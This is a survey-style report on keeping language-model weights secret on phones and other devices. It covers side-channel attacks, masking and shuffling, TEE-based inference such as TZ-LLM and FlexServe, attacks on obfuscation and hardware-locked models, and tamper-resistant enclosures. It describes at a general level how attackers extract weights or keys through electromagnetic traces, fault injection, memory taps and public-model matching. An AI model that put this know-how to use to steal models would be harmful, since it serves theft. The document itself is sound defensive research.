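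Cryptographic keys leak in the same way and are usually the better target. An AES key is 16 to 32 bytes long, whereas Apple's smaller on-device language model has 3 billion weights. If recovering each weight took one second, recovering the whole model would take 95 years. An attacker who measures the circuit that decrypts the model file may need to recover only the key, so protecting a model starts with protecting that circuit.

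### Attacks on real edge accelerators

Accelerators are harder to measure than simple processors because they do many multiplications at once. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues still recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, by applying the correlation method described above to the GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Their targets were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and much smaller than language models.

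In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recovered the design, but not the weights, of models running on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. They identified each layer's type, size and other settings by comparing the chip's emissions with those from candidate layers they ran themselves. They report 99.91% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. A competitor could use the design to train a similar model, or as a first step towards recovering the weights.

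The two experiments show that it is risky to assume nobody can measure a valuable vision model in a camera. They are weaker evidence about phones, because development boards give an attacker easy access to the chip, while memory stacked on a phone's processor can get in the way of the coil. A language model also has thousands of times as many weights as a typical image classifier, and a partial copy with many errors may be worthless.

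### Masking and shuffling

The defences either remove the link between the data and the measurement or make the measurement harder to interpret. Masking removes the link by splitting each secret value into random parts and calculating with them separately. To hide the weight 3, for example, the chip might draw the random number 200 and store 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 if the numbers wrap around at 256. The next time it might use 17 and 242. Each part alone is random, so measuring one reveals nothing about the weight. An attacker has to combine measurements of both, which takes many more traces.

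Multiplication is easy to mask because the chip can multiply each part by the input and add the results later. Functions that depend on whether a number is positive are harder to mask, since neither part alone reveals the sign of the total. Oesch and colleagues stress that masking has to cover these functions and transfers to memory as well, because a single unprotected step can reveal the secret.

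Masking makes a chip larger, slower or both. Oesch and colleagues cite neural-network circuits in which it increased the area-delay product, the chip's area multiplied by its computing time, by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. If the maker took the whole increase as computing time, an answer that takes 8 seconds on an iPhone would take about 40. Other designs could do better or worse, but few phone buyers would accept a slowdown close to that to protect the maker's secrets.

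A survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise found masking computationally infeasible on the microcontrollers in simple sensors, where secure boot is still practical. Phones have more computing power to spare. A maker could also mask only the circuit that handles keys, a small part of the chip, and leave the accelerator unmasked.

Shuffling adds less overhead. A neural network layer adds up many products, and their order doesn't matter, so the chip can calculate them in a new random order each time. If it shuffles 100 multiplications, it uses a particular weight at a given moment in only 1 run out of 100 on average. When the attacker averages measurements over many runs, the signals from different weights therefore mix together.

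The chip also leaks information when it produces the random order. Oesch and colleagues cite two studies that recovered the order from side-channel traces. An attacker who knows the order can sort the measurements and continue as if the chip had not shuffled them. The random-number generator and the circuit that applies the order therefore need as much protection as the weights, which reduces the savings.

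### Changing the weights without changing the model

Another defence keeps changing the weights that an attacker is trying to measure. This works because many different sets of weights give exactly the same output. Suppose an artificial neuron produces a 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 4, which gives 12. If the device doubles the weights leading into the neuron and halves the one leading out, the neuron produces a 6, the next layer multiplies it by 2, and the result is still 12. The device can also swap two neurons, as long as it swaps their connections to the next layer too.

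Oesch and colleagues write this out for a layer with the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer turns the input *x* into *h*, and the next one turns *h* into *z*:

*h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  *z* = *Vh* + *c*

*W* and *V* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are constants that the model has also learned. Let *P* reorder the neurons and let *D* multiply each by a positive number of its own. The device replaces the weights with:

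*W*′ = *DPW*,  *b*′ = *DPb*,  *V*′ = *VP*<sup>T</sup>*D*<sup>−1</sup>

Here *P*<sup>T</sup> restores the original order and *D*<sup>−1</sup> undoes the multiplication. ReLU treats each neuron separately, so reordering before or after it makes no difference. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't turn a negative number into a positive one, so that too can move outside the function:

*h*′ = ReLU(*DP*(*Wx* + *b*)) = *DP* ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) = *DPh*

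The next layer then cancels both changes:

*V*′*h*′ + *c* = *VP*<sup>T</sup>*D*<sup>−1</sup>*DPh* + *c* = *Vh* + *c* = *z*

A device could choose a new *P* and *D* every time it starts, or even for every answer. An attacker who averages thousands of traces would then be averaging traces of different numbers. The chip company NXP described this idea in a 2024 patent application, and Oesch and colleagues mainly discuss how to use and test it.

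Reordering and rescaling the weights is weaker protection than masking. Reordering moves the values without hiding them, and multiplying by positive numbers leaves every sign unchanged, so an attacker can still see which neurons are active. If the device changes the weights only when it starts, the owner can leave it running and collect all the traces in one session. Changing them for every answer takes extra computing and memory. The transformed weights are also a complete, working model, so an attacker who recovers one full set doesn't need the originals.

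The equations assume exact arithmetic, while phones store weights as small, rounded numbers. Multiplying these can cause overflows or rounding errors that change the model's answers. The scaling step also doesn't work with functions such as GELU, which many language models use, although reordering does. Connections that skip layers need matching changes. Integrity checks become more complicated because the hash of the weights changes each time, so the device has to prove that the new weights came from the approved ones.

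Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method makes a usable model harder to recover than masking and shuffling already do. They want designers to test any such defence against attackers who know about it and adapt, and to publish the results along with how much extra chip area, memory, time and energy it needs. None of these defences stops an attacker from asking the model many questions and training a copy on its answers.

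## Can a device run a model without revealing its weights to the owner?

A phone can hide a model's weights from an owner who controls the phone's ordinary software, and recent prototypes do so with a modest loss of speed. Their designers don't claim to stop someone who taps the memory bus or glitches the chip.

The weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and the obvious place is the trusted execution environment (TEE). But a TEE usually has little memory, and on phones the accelerator is normally managed by the main operating system, which the owner may control.

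An attacker could copy the protected file, recover weights that work on other machines, or imitate the model by training another model on its answers to many questions. Oesch and colleagues treat these as separate outcomes because a defence can prevent one without preventing the others. For example, encryption makes a copied file useless without its key, but it doesn't prevent imitation, which doesn't require the file.

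Researchers have worked on theft more than on other threats. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of AI on devices and found that half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, which is the aim of about a quarter of the attacks. Roughly a third of the attack studies involve deceptive inputs, yet no defence study in the review deals with them.

### Running a whole language model in the TEE

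In *TZ-LLM* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues put entire language models inside a TEE built with Arm's TrustZone. One of their test models was Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and needs about 8 GB when each weight takes 8 bits. Reserving that much memory permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the TEE has to take memory when someone uses the model and release it afterwards.

TrustZone makes this slow because it can protect only eight contiguous regions of memory. If other apps' data is in the way, the phone has to move it first. The simplest design adds 11.6 seconds before the model can start on a prompt. Making room in memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, starting the inference software takes 2.3 and decrypting the weights takes 0.9. Most of the rest is spent reading the weights from flash storage. Because the TEE can't use the NPU, the main processor then takes another 164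 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

Wang and colleagues hide most of the loading time by preparing weights just before the model uses them. A language model runs its layers in a fixed order, so the order of the weights is always predictable. While the NPU computes one layer, the main processor can decrypt the next, the storage can deliver the one after that, and the phone can clear memory for later ones.

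The operating system still reads the file from storage, but it handles only encrypted data. It places the data in the newly cleared memory, and the TEE then locks that memory and decrypts the weights there. After the model answers, the TEE can keep the first layers in memory so that the next answer starts sooner. It releases the last layers first, which keeps the protected region contiguous.

This method suits models that use all their weights for every prompt. If a model uses only some groups of weights, TZ-LLM still loads all the groups. Apple's larger on-device model selects groups of weights in this way, so TZ-LLM would need changes to run it.

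The NPU was the second problem. The NPU driver on the test board, which is the software that operates the NPU, has about 60,000 lines of code. Moving all of it into the TEE would add many places for a security mistake. Switching between two complete drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time.

The team therefore split the driver. The ordinary operating system keeps the large part, which handles scheduling and power. The TEE gets about 1,000 lines that start a calculation and collect the result. When the model's turn comes, the small driver takes over in a strict order:

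1. It blocks the operating system from the NPU's controls.
2. It waits for any calculation already running on the NPU to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory.

If the last two steps were reversed, a program the owner had started earlier could still be running on the NPU and copy the weights out. The small driver also numbers the model's calculations, so the operating system can't repeat them or change their order.

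TZ-LLM shortened the wait for the first token by an average of 76.1% to 90.9% compared with the simple design, depending on the model and the type of task. Much of this gain comes from using the NPU, which any unprotected app can already do. The slowdown from keeping the weights secret is better measured against an unprotected version that also loads its weights from flash storage for each request. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than that version to produce the first token and generated the rest of the answer 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

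The slowdown is much greater if the unprotected model is already in memory. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for the first token on short chat prompts. Keeping more layers in the TEE shortens this wait but leaves less memory for other apps.

The threat model excludes physical attacks on memory, which an owner with a workbench would try, "because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption". The team expects future hardware to solve this, but on current phones, someone who managed to attach a memory interposer could record the unencrypted weights. The design also relies on secure boot to protect the TEE's software. A glitching attack at start-up could undermine that protection, as one did in Tesla's Hardware 4 computer.

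TZ-LLM also lets the operating system measure how much memory each part of the model takes and how long each NPU calculation lasts. This could expose the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

### Protecting memory page by page

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) avoids the search for unbroken memory. It lets the operating system choose which memory to hand over but stops it from reading that memory afterwards. Two members of the TZ-LLM team also worked on FlexServe.

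It does this with a small monitoring program that runs beneath the operating system. Processors divide memory into blocks called pages and use tables to find them. The monitor controls a second table that the operating system can't change. When the monitor removes a page from this table, neither the operating system nor its apps can reach that page. The pages can be anywhere in memory, so the phone doesn't have to move other data. Handing over 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken region.

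The monitor controls access to the NPU in the same way. It reuses the ordinary driver but isolates it in a separate compartment while the model runs. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds.

FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast as a simple TrustZone design on average, and 2.44 times as fast as an improved one with NPU support and overlapping loading. The improved design resembles TZ-LLM but is a different system. FlexServe's advantage over the improved design depends on how full the memory is, and the two were about equally fast when no other programs were using memory and they started without cached weights.

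Wang and colleagues had considered page tables for TZ-LLM and rejected them. In their tests, the second table slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by 9.8% at worst, even when nobody was using the model. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.46%, so they turn the protection off when the model has been idle for a while. Before the protection comes back on, a component in TrustZone's own memory checks that nobody has changed the monitor. This seems a good solution for occasional use, but a phone that uses its model all day would be slowed most of the time.

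FlexServe can also sign a statement that links an answer to the request that produced it. Another device can then check that the answer came from the protected model, which an ordinary start-up measurement can't show.

None of this improves protection against physical attacks, which Wu and colleagues exclude along with side channels. They also assume that the operating system is uncompromised when the phone starts and that an attacker takes it over later. This assumption fits malware better than an owner who starts the phone with an altered system. Both prototypes ran on development boards with 16 GB of memory, and neither team tested a commercial phone.

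### Hiding only some of the layers

Putting part of a model in the TEE takes fewer computing resources than protecting all of it. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with image classifiers when a TEE on a small device typically had about 16 MB of memory. The first layers ran in the ordinary system, which passed their results to the last layers in TrustZone. Hiding only the final layer added 3% to the running time, and filling the whole TEE added up to 10%.

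The team tested membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular picture was in the training data. The last layers reveal the most about this, and hiding one of them reduced the attacker's success to that of random guessing. Preventing theft of the weights was not the team's main goal.

DarkneTZ's protection failed against an attacker who knew where the model came from. Developers often fine-tune a public model on private data, so the private version still resembles the public one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, used that resemblance to attack five kinds of partial protection. Their attacker copies the exposed layers from the device, fills the gaps with layers from the public model, and then briefly trains the combined model on the private model's answers so that the parts work together. The attacker is limited to querying the private model on fewer than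 1% as many examples as the developer used to train it.

In one test, the private model sorted small photographs into 100 categories. An attacker with all its weights had a copy that was 81.6% accurate, while an attacker who could see only its answers built one that was 15.4% accurate. When DarkneTZ hid the last layer, the stolen copy was still 70.1% accurate.

Across five model designs and four sets of images, copies stolen from DarkneTZ were 4.27 times as accurate as copies built from the model's answers alone. The ratio was 4.57 with no protection and between 3.85 and 4.56 with the other four kinds of protection. DarkneTZ also hid the training data much less well than its designers had found, because this attacker could use the stolen copy to learn about that data.

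These designs fail because the developer decides what to hide only after training the model. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, so the exposed layers also contain private information. With TEESlice, the developer decides before training, leaving the public model unchanged, adding small private parts and training only those. The private parts run in the TEE, while the ordinary accelerator does most of the computation with weights that anyone could already download.

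The private parts have to be small enough for the TEE, so the training program starts with large ones and shrinks them until accuracy would fall by more than a set amount. On the test with 100 categories, the stolen copy's accuracy dropped to 10.9%. Li and colleagues say TEESlice protects a model as well as hiding all of it would, with a tenth of the computation that earlier partial designs needed. On average, though, copies stolen from TEESlice were 1.32 times as accurate as copies built from the model's answers alone, which is slightly worse than equal protection but far better than the older designs achieved.

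For language models, the private parts can be LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained during fine-tuning. TEESlice would suit a company that adapts a public model to its own medical records. It offers little to a developer who trained a whole model in secret, because no part of that model is safe to leave unprotected. Wang and colleagues also object that developers have to change their models to use it.

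### Disguising weights for an untrusted accelerator

Another approach keeps the accelerator outside the TEE but disguises what it receives. Slalom, an early system of this kind, disguises the user's data. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W*. The TEE adds random numbers *r* to the input, and the accelerator multiplies the result by *W*. The TEE then subtracts *rW*, which it worked out in advance:

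(*x* + *r*)*W* − *rW* = *xW*

The accelerator never receives *x*, and the TEE can check the result without repeating the whole multiplication. Slalom therefore protects a customer's data on someone else's server, but it doesn't hide the weights from a phone's owner, because the accelerator needs *W* to do the calculation.

To hide the weights, the TEE must also disguise *W*. Adding a full table of random numbers would work, but removing their effect takes as much computing as the original multiplication, so using the accelerator would save no work. Designers have used simpler disguises that a TEE can undo quickly.

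Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September 2026 that these disguises share a weakness. They examined seven published schemes and found that all of them draw on the same four operations. Six schemes use only one of these, while the seventh, ArrowCloak, combines three. A disguise that used all four would turn the weights *W* into

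*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

*S* changes a few individual weights. *L* adds a pattern with a simple structure, *D* multiplies each column of the table by its own number, and Π reorders the columns.

The operations leave the direction of each column almost unchanged. For example, multiplying a column with the weights 3 and 4 by 2 gives 6 and 8, which are in the same ratio. If the public base model has a column with 3.1 and 3.9, an attacker can guess that the two columns correspond. Real columns contain hundreds of numbers or more, so a close match is unlikely to be an accident. Changing a few of the numbers barely affects the direction. The attacker can also remove the added pattern, because it affects only a few of the many possible directions.

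Many schemes regularly change how they disguise the weights so that an attacker can't learn from repeated observations. Zhou and colleagues' attack exploits these changes by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights, lining up the columns and separating the changing pattern from the weights underneath. It then matches the columns to the public model and fine-tunes the result with less than 1% of the original amount of training data. The attacker only records what the TEE sends to the accelerator and doesn't interfere with the device.

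The researchers tested five published schemes and a combination of all four operations. The stolen copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the undisguised weights and 62.5% for one who had only the public model and the same small amount of data. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks were classification, so the results don't show how well a stolen copy would hold a conversation. The attack also needs a public model related to the private one. Even so, the results are strong evidence against using these disguises for fine-tuned models.

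Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns and rows together. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%, about the same as an attacker achieves without the weights. But in one test, the stolen copy was 66.9% accurate, compared with 51.2% for the attacker without the weights. The researchers didn't adapt their attack to the new disguise, and they say they don't claim it is secure in general.

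### Models that need a key to work

Some developers accept that an attacker will copy the file, so they try to make the copy useless on other hardware. In a hardware-locked model, the weights give correct answers only on a chip that has a secret key. Oesch and colleagues cite HPNN (2020) as an example.

In a simplified lock, each bit of the key could decide whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's result, for instance turning 5 into −5. The developer trains the model with these reversals in place, so a chip without the key gets many signs wrong and its answers make no sense.

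The key can leak through the model's behaviour, even if nobody can read it from the chip. With a simple lock like this one, an attacker could try both values of a bit and see which brings the copy's answers closer to those of the real device. Oesch and colleagues report that later researchers recovered key information from locked models without reading the key directly. Those researchers used the model's structure, its locked weights, and queries to a working version that returned scores along with its answers. An attacker can therefore sometimes recover usable weights from a locked file, even when simply copying the file doesn't work.

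Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, use a lock that doesn't require a special accelerator or any new training. The team, most of whom worked at Samsung, splits each table of weights into two parts:

*W* = *W̃* + *L*

*L* is a compact table that captures the strongest patterns in the weights. The device stores *W̃* openly, while *L* goes into a LoRA adapter. The developer then removes the most important part of the adapter, and the TEE stores that part as the key.

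The models worked as before with the key, but without it GPT-2, an early language model, just repeated the same letter and quotation mark. On an image generator, the lock added 0.19% to the number of weights and 0.22% to the running time on a phone, although the phone had only enough memory to time one section of the model.

Fine-tuning could repair part of the damage. The lock lowered a standard measure of how well the pictures matched their descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118, but an attacker who retrained the model on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to such attacks rather than the guarantees of real encryption, and they exclude attacks that use side channels or stolen keys. If an ordinary accelerator uses the key, the key has to leave the TEE, and an owner who controls the operating system could then copy it.

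### Imitating the model

An owner can query a model and use its answers to train a copy, without defeating any of these protections. Li and colleagues note that this usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate model than stealing the weights. Their attacker did badly partly because the test allowed so few queries.

An offline phone can't easily enforce such a limit. In the iPhone test described earlier, a small language model took 8 seconds to read a long prompt and write a reply. At that pace, one phone could produce about 75,600 replies in a week. That may be enough to copy a narrow skill, such as sorting messages, but a general assistant would probably need far more. A developer can make imitation harder by returning only the answer and withholding the scores behind it. Attackers would then also lack the scores that helped to unlock hardware-locked models. Limiting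 the number of questions would work too, but it would also affect honest customers.

The table applies the four attacker profiles to each approach, based on the published tests and the attacks each team chose to exclude. Laboratory attackers (A4) have no column because none of the teams claims to stop them.

| Approach | A1: asks questions | A2: controls the software | A3: holds the device |
|---|---|---|---|
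| Encrypting only the stored file | Can imitate the model | Can copy readable weights from memory | Can't use the stored file, but can attack the running device |
| Whole model in the TEE (TZ-LLM, FlexServe) | Can imitate the model | Stopped, if the TEE's software and any monitor are sound | Can't use the stored file; memory taps, glitches and side channels remain |
| Some layers in the TEE (DarkneTZ) | Can imitate the model | Can rebuild a close copy with the help of a public model | Can use the same method |
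| Private parts in the TEE (TEESlice) | Can imitate the model | Largely stopped, if the rest of the model is public | Physical attacks and side channels excluded |
| Older weight disguises | Can imitate the model | Can rebuild a close copy with the help of a public model | Can use the same method |
| Zhou and colleagues' new disguise | Can imitate the model | Mostly stopped in tests, but not against an adapted attack | Side channels excluded |
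| Hardware-locked model (HPNN) | Can imitate the model | A plain copy fails, but queries can help to recover the key | Depends on how well the chip protects the key |
| LoREnc | Can imitate the model | Partly stopped in tests, if the key stays in the TEE | Side channels and stolen keys excluded |

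## What does tamper-resistant design add, and what does it cost?

Software can't stop someone who glitches a phone's chip or taps its memory, so the physical design has to protect against these attacks. Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device, as a torn seal does. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to open, for example by setting its circuits in hard resin. Tamper response erases the device's secrets or shuts it down when someone breaks in. Tamper response predates electronics, since some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when someone opened the case, according to *Tamper Resistance*.

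Tamper evidence is only useful if somebody inspects the device. A bank can check the seals on its own machines, but a model developer can't check a customer's phone. By the time anyone noticed a broken seal, the weights could be on the internet, so a developer needs tamper resistance or tamper response to protect weights on phones.

### Ports, sensors and shields

The cheapest measure is to blow a fuse that disables the chip's debug ports, which give access to its memory. Anderson describes several ways around it. An attacker with a microscope can find the fuse and bridge it with two fine needles. If the chip records the lock in flash memory, the attacker can try to flip the bit that holds it. Some makers leave the port working but protect it with a password, and researchers have found such passwords.

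Voltage and clock sensors detect the kind of disturbance that broke the original Xbox One's security after twelve years. Makers of smartcards, the small security chips in bank cards and SIMs, added clock sensors after attackers slowed the clock and read the chip's memory with an electron microscope. But cheap card readers supplied such an erratic clock signal at power-up that the sensors raised many false alarms. Card makers eventually put the clock inside the chip.

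Sensors can also help an attacker. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*, a discussion among chip specialists, Mike Borza of Synopsys warned about the temperature and voltage sensors used to manage a chip. Someone who can read them may be able to heat parts of the chip, or change their speed, in ways that open it to attack. Mohit Arora of Synaptics added that a physical attack that used to cost $5,000 now costs $100 or $200.

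Metal shielding blocks the radio emissions that can reveal keys and weights. A sensor shield detects someone cutting into the chip. The chip maker STM introduced one in 1995 that uses a fine line zigzagging across the chip's top layer. If the chip finds a break or short circuit in the line at power-up, it overwrites its keys.

This shield does nothing while the power is off. An attacker can then drill through the mesh with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. They fill the hole with insulator, drill a narrower hole through that, and fill it with metal to connect to the circuit below. Laboratories rent these machines out for about $100 an hour, though skilled operators are scarcer than the machines. The shield also covers only the front of the chip. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so attackers can aim a laser at the transistors from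 behind.

A good design can also fail against an attack that nobody had thought of. In 2001 Anderson advised the chip company Actel on a chip with countermeasures against all the attacks they knew about. His colleague Sergei Skorobogatov later used a detector sold to amateur astronomers to read the chip's encryption keys from the faint light that transistors emit when they switch.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

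An attacker can read a key from a chip's fuses by stripping the chip layer by layer and applying a chemical stain that makes the fuses visible. A maker can avoid storing the key by using a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips.

One common type uses ordinary memory cells. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and most settle the same way every time because of slight imbalances in their transistors. The chip reads a group of cells, corrects the few that came out differently, and uses the result as its key, so there is no stored key to find while the power is off.

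The key is vulnerable when the chip uses it, because some program has to read it and an attacker can probe the wires it travels over. Factories also try to eliminate the variation that a PUF relies on, so a change in the manufacturing process can suddenly make a design insecure. Researchers have tried to build PUFs that give each chip its own answers to thousands of challenges, but others have used machine learning to model the circuits and predict the answers.

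The variation can also come from the packaging. In 2000, Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed filling a chip's package with metal fibres and deriving the key from their measured properties. Drilling through the package would then destroy the key.

### The sealed boxes that banks use

Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, which are small computers in strong metal cases, partly because they don't trust their own staff with the keys. In early modules, the power supply of the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Dishonest maintenance engineers were the hardest attackers to stop, because engineers had legitimate reasons to open the case. They could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

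Makers responded by moving batteries and other serviceable parts outside a sealed core, which they set in epoxy resin. A patient attacker could scrape the resin away with a knife and place a probe on a chip. IBM then wound thin wire through the resin, so that cutting the wire would erase the keys. Attackers can defeat this by slowly sandblasting the resin until the wires show and then connecting a bypass around them.

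IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, used a better barrier. Four overlapping zigzag tracks ran through a plastic sheet, and the surrounding material was chemically similar to the sheet, so anyone cutting in would have trouble finding the tracks, let alone bypassing them. An aluminium shield sat inside the sheet, and a filter on the power supply removed signals that could reveal the computation.

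Erasing a key completely is also hard. After one module had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys. Cold also preserves data. Below about −20°C, one common kind of memory keeps its contents for several seconds without power, and in liquid nitrogen for minutes. An attacker could freeze the module, cut the power, break through the mesh and move the memory chips to another machine. Better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms.

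Anderson and his students attacked the IBM 4758 security processor from 2000 to 2005 and never defeated its physical protections, but they found a sequence of ordinary commands that made its banking software reveal PINs and keys. A sealed AI chip would have the same weakness, because its software must accept requests from outside.

### What a certificate tests

A buyer can't judge a sensing mesh by looking at the box, so governments set standards for it. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3, is the US government's standard for products that protect keys. It builds on an international standard with four security levels, now in a new edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises what FIPS 140-3 requires of the hardware:

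| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when someone tampers with a cover or door; resistance to probing through openings; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and fault injection |

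The most important difference is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 module can respond when someone opens the lid but not when someone cuts through the side. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 module, and that few bankers who buy these modules know how large the gap is. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with a level 4 rating in 2025.

A certificate also has a limited scope. The 4758's top rating covered its hardware, so it remained valid while Anderson's team extracted keys through the software. In a phone, a certified security chip could protect a model's encryption key while the unencrypted weights sat in ordinary memory outside the chip. AMD notes that its chips can meet many of the requirements, but the company that builds the finished product has to supply the coatings and the enclosure.

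Certification is also slow. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. Certificates under the previous standard were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, though NIST still supports using the products they cover in existing systems.

### A sealed enclosure for AI chips

*Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines how to adapt these boxes to data-centre accelerators. The proposed design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would let AI developers prove how they use their chips. An added guarantee processor would check what the accelerator does, and a secure enclosure would stop the owner from interfering with either.

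*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) outlines an enclosure that contains the accelerator, all its memory and the guarantee processor. This would also stop an attacker from placing an interposer on the memory bus. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs their reports.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a break-in. A circuit can measure the electrical resistance or capacitance of a mesh in the walls, which changes if someone cuts it. A radio transmitter inside can check whether its signals still reflect off the interior in the same way, although researchers have tested one such prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors look for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. Several sensors should be able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker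 can't disable the system by defeating one part. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the machine.

The enclosure could also serve as a PUF, with a key derived from the electrical properties of its mesh. This needs no battery, but recreating the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. A fast attack could therefore succeed before the chip detected the damage.

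The right response depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the keys is enough to keep stored secrets from an attacker. If the enclosure also has to enforce rules on how the chip is used in future, the owner could accept the loss of the keys and go on using the freed chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider destroying the accelerator:

- Large capacitors could send a surge of voltage through it. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
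- Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches inside the chip could change permanently and leave it unusable. The chip's designer would have to build them in from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn through critical parts. This is the most experimental option.

Heat and repairs cause most of the practical difficulty. A current accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while a barrier around both has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, or a closed cooling loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

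For security, nobody should be able to reopen a sealed enclosure, but this also prevents engineers from replacing broken parts. The operator would have to install spare chips inside beforehand or throw away working chips along with broken ones. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,000 accelerators, which stopped 466 times. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. If each accelerator hypothetically had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 of them would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure that year.

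Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. This estimate covers an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, not the harder version that destroys the chip. The full system, including the guarantee processor and its software, would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. The plan includes testing by outside attackers, which has not happened yet.

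They also acknowledge that governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. They argue that an enclosure only has to make cheating cost more than it gains. This is a reasonable standard for a limit on computing power, because a cheater might have to open thousands of chips. It is much less reassuring for secret weights, since opening one device could be enough to expose them.

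### Why a server is easier to seal than a phone

A server has room for a thick enclosure, fans or liquid cooling, and a permanent power supply. It also sits in a guarded building, which an attacker has to get through before attacking the chip. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting valuable models in data centres, combines entrance chambers that stop people from following others in, shielded racks, and accelerators that decrypt data only internally.

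A phone produces far less heat but has no fan, and its heat escapes through a case a few millimetres thick. A layer of resin and mesh around the chip would take up space and could trap heat. The sensors would need constant power, but people let phone batteries run flat. At that point the phone must either stop detecting attacks or erase its keys. Sealing only the processor and memory would still let a shop replace the screen or battery, but a fault inside the seal would mean replacing the main components.

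Price may be the biggest obstacle. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that data-centre operators would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. An increase of 2% would pay for $600 of protection on a $30,000 server part, but only $16 on an $800 phone. Anderson contrasts a bank module at about $2,000 with a smartcard at about $2. A phone maker can only afford something close to the smartcard, which is large enough to guard keys but not to run a language model.

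Cars and games consoles fall in between. A car can carry a larger and more expensive enclosure, but the enclosure has to withstand winters, vibration and years of repairs by independent garages.

### When the alarm is false

A device that erases its secrets at the first sign of an attack will sometimes do so by mistake. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, so a module that treats freezing as an attack can't be shipped safely by ordinary air freight. Anderson's team bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

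Phones are handled more roughly than bank equipment. If a maker sells 100 million phones and the tamper sensor in each one raises a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average, false alarms would still ruin 10,000 phones a year. Making the sensor less sensitive would save some of those phones but let more real attacks through.

Attackers can also set off the alarm on purpose. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could switch off a satellite or a heart monitor this way just when people depend on it. Damaging the enclosure is enough to trigger the alarm, even if the attacker never gets through it. Anderson lists electromagnetic interference among the causes of false alarms, so a strong radio signal might disable a drone that stops working whenever its alarm goes off.

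Designers can reduce this danger by making the device erase only what an attacker wants to steal. A heart monitor could delete the key to its secret model and keep checking the pulse with a simpler program that isn't secret. Destroying the chip makes more sense in a data centre, where a false alarm costs money but rarely endangers anyone.

### When one device is already broken

Some attackers will get into any affordable device, so designers also have to limit what an attacker gains. The first step is to give every device its own keys. Pay-TV cards often shared a single secret key, so anyone who extracted it could make and sell counterfeit cards in large numbers. Bank cards have separate keys, so breaking one exposes only one account. Oesch and colleagues add that each device should have limited authority and none should be able to sign updates for the others.

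Separate keys do less for a secret model, because all the phones still decrypt the same weights.

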